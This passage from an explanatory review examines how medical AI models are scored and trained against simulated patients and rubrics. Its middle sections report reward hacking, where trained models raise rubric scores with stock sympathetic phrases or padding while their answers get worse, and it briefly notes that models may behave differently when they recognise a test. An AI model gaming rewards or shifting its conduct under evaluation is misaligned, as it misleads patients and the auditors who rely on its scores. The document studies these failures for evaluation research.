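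| AMIE | Actors, then clinic patients | Physicians, actors and patients | Scoring and generalization; a little on extrapolation | High marks for manner, but no check on whether AMIE knew what patients believed |
| Oxford trial | Members of the public, then GPT-4o | Doctors' answer key | Extrapolation from simulated users to people | The simulator did much better than people and predicted their results poorly |
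| PatientSim and other realistic simulators | Language models | Clinicians, other people and judge models, who rate the patient | Extrapolation | Transcripts can pass for human, but simulated patients vary too little and few have a fixed record of their fears |
| HealthBench | Nobody (the user's messages are fixed) | A judge model | Scoring | The judge agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other |
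| MedPI | A language model | Judge models | Scoring, with no reported check against clinicians | Detailed profiles of nine models, of unknown accuracy |
| MedConceal | A language model with a list of hidden concerns | Judge models, using the list | A claim about an ability | Models rated as empathetic often failed to deal with the concern, and some correct answers may be guesses |
| Paired patients and internal states | Scripted patients, or characters in stories and games | Answer keys, probes and interventions | A claim about an ability | Models can state a belief and then fail to use it; no published test uses patients |

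In every case, the result depends on the patient, the rubric and the rater as well as on the candidate. No study has yet combined real patients with a record of what they believe. The examinations and the AMIE studies involve people, but nobody compared what the patient believed with what the candidate thought the patient believed. MedConceal and the paired tests allow that comparison only for patients who are programs or written characters.

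### Training a doctor model on simulated patients

Developers now also use patient simulators and rubrics to train medical models through reinforcement learning. The model generates replies, and training makes those that receive higher rewards more likely.

*Doctor-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor model of the same name, trained using three copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. One copy plays the doctor, another plays the patient, and the third acts as the judge. Only the doctor copy was trained, on 100,000 simulated dialogues with at most ten turns on each side.

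At each turn, the doctor model reads the conversation so far, together with two similar past exchanges that earned high rewards, and writes a reply. The patient model answers. The judge then gives the doctor's turn eight marks, S, each from −5 to +5. A negative mark for safety makes the reward −1, whatever the other marks are, and a negative mark for reasoning or medical accuracy makes it −0.75. Otherwise the reward is

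reward = Σ wS / (5 × Σ w)

The weight w is 1 for safety, reasoning and accuracy, 0.8 for gathering information, 0.7 for completeness and agreement with an expert standard, and 0.5 for empathy and humility. The weights add up to 6.2, so the divisor is 31. The diagnosis receives a separate reward of 1, 0.5 or 0 when the conversation ends.

Suppose the doctor model tries two replies to the bus driver that are identical except that one adds, "You're in good hands, and we'll sort this out together." If that sentence raises the empathy mark from 1 to 4, it adds 0.5 × 3 / 31, or about 0.05, to the reward. Training compares replies to the same conversation, so even a small advantage makes the warmer reply more likely next time. The judge's instructions define empathy and clarity as "simple and reassuring language", and none of the eight marks depends on identifying whether she fears for her life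 or for her job, so the sentence adds the same amount in either case.

Lai and colleagues tested the trained model on MAQuE, a benchmark of simulated consultations. Its empathy score rose from 43.2 before training to 93.8, but reached only 63.2 when the training left out the turn-by-turn reward. Its score for how thoroughly its questions covered the relevant topics rose much less, from 33.5 to 38.5. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 49% to 60%, so the training improved more than tone.

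GPT-5 had the best diagnostic accuracy on the same benchmark, at 67%, but scored only 47.8 for empathy. Doctor-R1 has only 8 billion parameters, so its higher empathy score more likely comes from practice at sounding reassuring than from representing patients twice as well as GPT-5 does. That practice may also be why it so often reassured Han and colleagues' simulated patients when it needed to ask them something.

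A reward can also discourage the questions a system needs to ask to model a person. *Real-World Doctor Agent with Proactive Consultation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a system that gains 1 point when the simulated patient answers a question and loses 2 when the patient refuses. The rule is meant to prevent repetitive and unhelpful questions. But if the patient answers with probability p, the expected gain is p − 2(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above two-thirds. The system would therefore lose points on average by asking the bus driver a question about work that she would probably avoid, although her refusal might reveal more than another answer about her heartbeat.

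*Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a larger, 32-billion-parameter system whose rubric changes during the conversation. Each simulated patient has a de-identified medical record, a personality type and a social background, so a patient short of money may resist an expensive treatment. A separate module checks what the patient says against the record and limits what the patient reveals unprompted.

Another model writes the rubrics. Clinicians chose criteria for sample cases and weighted them from −10 to +10, and the developers expanded this set to train the model. In a test on 100 cases, the model's criteria matched the clinicians' 92.7% of the time, but two criteria counted as a match if they belonged to the same dimension. "Uses a kind phrase" could therefore match "finds out what the patient is afraid of", since both could come under empathy.

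Baichuan-M2's reinforcement learning began with questions that have definite answers, moved on to single replies marked against generated rubrics, and ended with patient-simulator conversations. After each round of conversation, the rubric generator reads part of the dialogue and writes criteria for the doctor's next reply. This could reward some human modelling, because the generator can add a criterion about cost if a patient hints that money is tight. But like HealthBench's physicians, it can't write a criterion for a worry that the patient hasn't hinted at.

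Published scores for the same model can also differ widely. Baichuan-M2's developers report a score of 74.6 for emergency referrals on HealthBench, while Lai and colleagues report 20.2. Lai and colleagues used only 500 English conversations, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Their finding that Doctor-R1 beats Baichuan-M2 therefore needs to be replicated.

### Why a score loses meaning as a training target

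In systems not trained on a rubric, sympathetic phrases may be a reasonable sign of attention to the patient, because careful systems tend to show both. Training on the rubric can break that link by reinforcing the phrases directly. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less useful once people target it.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the judge's score as a sum:

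score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias term while true quality stalls or falls. It is usually hard to observe because nobody knows the true quality, so Wang and colleagues introduced biases deliberately. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on HealthBench and added a bonus of 0.5 to the judge's score whenever a reply contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, good wishes or self-praise. They used the same judge's score without the bonus to measure quality.

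| Training | HealthBench score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8 |
| Judge without a planted bias | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 44.4 |
| Bonus for good wishes | 43.2 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 36.1 |

The model learned to exploit all three biases, but not a fourth that favored a rare format. The bonus for good wishes is the closest to a reward for stock sympathetic phrases, and it eliminated nearly all the improvement the model would otherwise have made.

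Models tended to learn a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared more often in good replies than in bad ones. This is probably true of sympathetic phrases in medical conversations. If so, models would learn to use them early in training, before learning anything harder about patients.

### Gaining points without the quality

Real rubrics can have a similar effect without a planted bias. Baichuan-M2's developers noticed that rubric training pushed the model to "cover everything" in its replies. They added a small brevity bonus that applied only when scores were already good enough, so that the model could not earn it with short, poor replies.

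Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated the errors of a weak judge from the faults of the rubric itself. In one medical experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a fairly accurate judge, then had three much stronger models compare its replies with those of the untrained version. The stronger models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained version on 78.4% when they were not. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

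About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded a reply for containing something, and only 9% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. HealthBench has a similar imbalance, with 76% of its criteria rewarding what a reply contains and 23% rewarding what it avoids. An item such as "acknowledges the patient's fear" also checks only that something is present, so it can reward a reply that names the wrong fear.

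*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger reversal. Training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score on criteria that physicians had agreed on, which were not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote, "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in a long answer.

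The researchers also looked for the problem before any training, by editing the untrained model's replies to 300 clinical cases. Edits that named a concrete item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about the same size of change as harmless rewording produced. Anyone planning to train on a communication rubric could run the same check by adding "I can hear how worried you are" to replies and deleting the question that would have revealed the worry.

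These comparisons show that a higher rubric score can accompany worse answers, even when the judge applies the rubric well. All of them used judge models, and none measured how well a model represents people. They also used small models and single replies, so they don't show how much worse a large model's answers would get in a long conversation.

### Whether a harder rubric would require human modelling

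These failures may be an argument for better rubrics. If a model could earn points only by working out what the particular patient believes, training on the rubric would teach it to model people, and a high score would be good evidence that it does. Similarly, if every exam paper has new numbers, the easiest way for a student to pass may be to learn the arithmetic rather than memorise answers from past papers.

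*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a partial repair, which groups related criteria so that a reply earns nothing for a group unless it meets all of them. This recovered about a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria without any change to the wording. A fuller version, which also cancels a group's points for serious failures such as delaying urgent care, raised the score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

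Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, added a second measure to the reward. Recall is the weighted share of criteria that a reply meets, and precision is the share of its sentences that are both correct and necessary. The reward combines the two as

(1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

where β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. A long reply full of unnecessary sentences now scores badly even if it meets every criterion. On HealthBench, a judge model preferred replies from the model trained on recall alone to the untrained model's only 22.1% of the time. With precision in the reward, the figure was 74.1%.

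But a sentence counts as necessary only if it helps to meet a criterion. If no criterion mentions the bus driver's job, asking about her work lowers precision. Ryu and colleagues' reward would then discourage a question that could reveal a hidden concern, unless the rubric writer already knew about that concern.

Evidence from theory-of-mind training is mixed. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can reliably bring out theory of mind if the training data contains no shortcuts, and that several popular benchmarks contain them. Models trained to reason on cleaned data also did better on altered versions of the problems. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reports, in its title, a less encouraging result for small models trained by reinforcement learning. Both findings could be true if success depends on the data or on the size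 of the model.

Training may also fail to close the gap SimpleToM found between stating what someone believes and using that belief. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) trains models on conversations with simulated users whose mental states are known, then separately tests whether the models can identify mental states and whether their replies take account of the user.

Harder rubrics make sense in principle, but difficulty alone doesn't show whether a model represents people. HealthBench is hard largely because it demands so much medical content. Difficulty is more useful here when it comes from patients who seem alike but need different replies.

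A doctor model may learn about the patient simulator instead of about people. After 100,000 conversations with Qwen3-8B, it could learn which questions make Qwen3-8B disclose information. Testing it on patients kept out of training would not reveal this if the same simulator played them. The test needs a different simulator and judge, and ideally some human patients.

### Why a model that represents people may score low

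A low score also has several possible explanations. For example, a model may identify the patient's fear and give a short, well-chosen answer without the expected phrases. The clinicians in MedConceal received the lowest empathy ratings but addressed the main concern most often in conversations of similar length. GPT-5's empathy score of 47.8 on MAQuE could also reflect its style.

Scores also depend on the model's instructions. A hospital might tell its system to collect facts for a doctor and not to discuss emotions. The system would score badly on empathy because it followed those instructions.

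In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) largely reversed a low score with one instruction. They scored models in simulated emotional-support conversations on nine qualities, including holding back advice when the user wants to be heard. On a ten-point scale, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on this quality, but only 0.32 lower on average across all nine. They then told GPT-5 to reflect and validate the user's feelings and to give advice only if asked, and its score rose by 3.46 points, above GPT-4.1's usual level. The gain was smaller with two other judge models, at 1.67 and 1.50 points, so its size is uncertain, but GPT-5 scored higher with the instruction under all three.

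GPT-5 could evidently hold back advice when instructed to, but normally didn't. A model can follow that instruction in the same way with every user, so following it doesn't show that GPT-5 represented what a particular user wanted. A researcher could test for this by asking the model to name the user's concern, as in MedConceal.

Some tests give a model no chance to show whether it represents people. If a patient asks only whether she can take ibuprofen with her tablets, the model may be able to answer correctly without considering her fears. HealthBench scores single replies, which gives the model little room to show this ability, and a simulated patient who states every worry in the first message leaves little to infer.

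A model may also act differently when it recognises a test, so its conduct could be better or worse than it is elsewhere. For a safety auditor, a low score is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### Telling an absent ability from an unused one

In research on removing knowledge from language models, *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) classes an ability as concealed if a tester can bring it back with a prompt or other input, without further training. If no such input works, the ability counts as erased, although light fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) may still restore part of it.

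Whether fine-tuning can restore a missing ability depends on how the ability came to be missing. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch after filtering out text about potentially dangerous biology. The strictest filter removed the 8% to 9% of documents that contained at least two terms from a list. Filtering did not harm the models' general abilities. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred steps.

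In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) similarly filtered medical knowledge out of training data, removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. Filtering worked better on larger models. For the largest, it slowed learning about medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would.

Quick recovery therefore suggests that an ability was present but unused. A researcher could check for this in a doctor model that scores low on human modelling by fine-tuning it on a few hundred paired patients worried about side effects and cost, then testing it on pairs with other concerns, such as shame or fear of losing work. The new concerns would help show that the model hadn't just learned two stock replies. The researcher would also need to know how many examples a model without the ability requires. If the doctor model needed 300 examples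 and the comparison model 30,000 (invented figures), the doctor model probably already had most of the ability.

Without such a comparison, the fine-tuning may have taught the ability instead of revealing it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) makes this distinction and points out that learning from examples and reinforcement learning can each do either, so the training method alone doesn't show which one happened.

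A suitable comparison model would be hard to build. Medical text is relatively easy to filter out because it has its own vocabulary, but people's beliefs and wishes appear in novels, emails and court reports. A filter that removed them all would leave little ordinary language to learn from. O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt. Similarly, a model that had learned little about people might still reason about a patient if the prompt described the patient's beliefs.

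Slow recovery is weaker evidence than quick recovery. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned an artificial grammar and then stopped using some of its rules through fine-tuning. The rules took longer to recover after longer fine-tuning. For the simplest rules, retraining a fine-tuned network took longer than training a new one, because retraining first had to undo the suppression. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) reports that a small network can stop producing an output while keeping a recoverable internal trace of it. Neither experiment used a doctor model, but both give an auditor reason not to treat failed fine-tuning as proof of absence. Probes and interventions on the model's activations could provide separate evidence.

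### How far a score should change one's mind

A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly a score supports a claim. It is the probability of getting that score if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. To update a belief, multiply the odds before the test by this ratio:

odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

The percentages in this example are invented, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model represents people, which is odds of 1. Suppose also that 90% of models that represent people score high on a rubric, as do 60% of models that do not. A high score then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises the odds to 1.5 and the probability to 1.5/2.5, or 60%. A low score has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, which lowers the odds to 0.25 and the probability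 to 0.25/1.25, or 20%.

On these numbers, a low score is more informative than a high one. But a low score is less informative if some models represent people without showing it. If only 70% of models that represent people score high, the likelihood ratio for a low score is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, and a low score lowers the probability that a model represents people only from 50% to 43%.

| Invented situation | High scores among models that represent people | High scores among models that do not | Probability after a high score | Probability after a low score |
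|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Some models hold back | 70% | 60% | 54% | 43% |
| Developers trained on the rubric | 90% | 85% | 51% | 40% |
| Paired patients, and some models hold back | 70% | 5% | 93% | 24% |

Almost every model trained on the rubric scores high, so a high score is almost no evidence that a model represents the patient. Passing the paired test is much stronger evidence, because few models pass it without representing the patient. The paired test and the rubric miss equally many of the models that hold back.

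The auditor's conclusion also depends on the starting probability. If a developer had removed most text about people from the training data, the auditor might start at 10%, and a high score on the ordinary rubric would raise the probability only to 14%.

Adding more tests of the same kind may not help much. If ten high scores were independent and each multiplied the odds by 1.5, together they would multiply the odds by about 58 and raise the probability from 50% to 98%. But if the same stock phrases earned the points on all ten tests, the other nine scores would add almost nothing, and the probability would stay near 60%.
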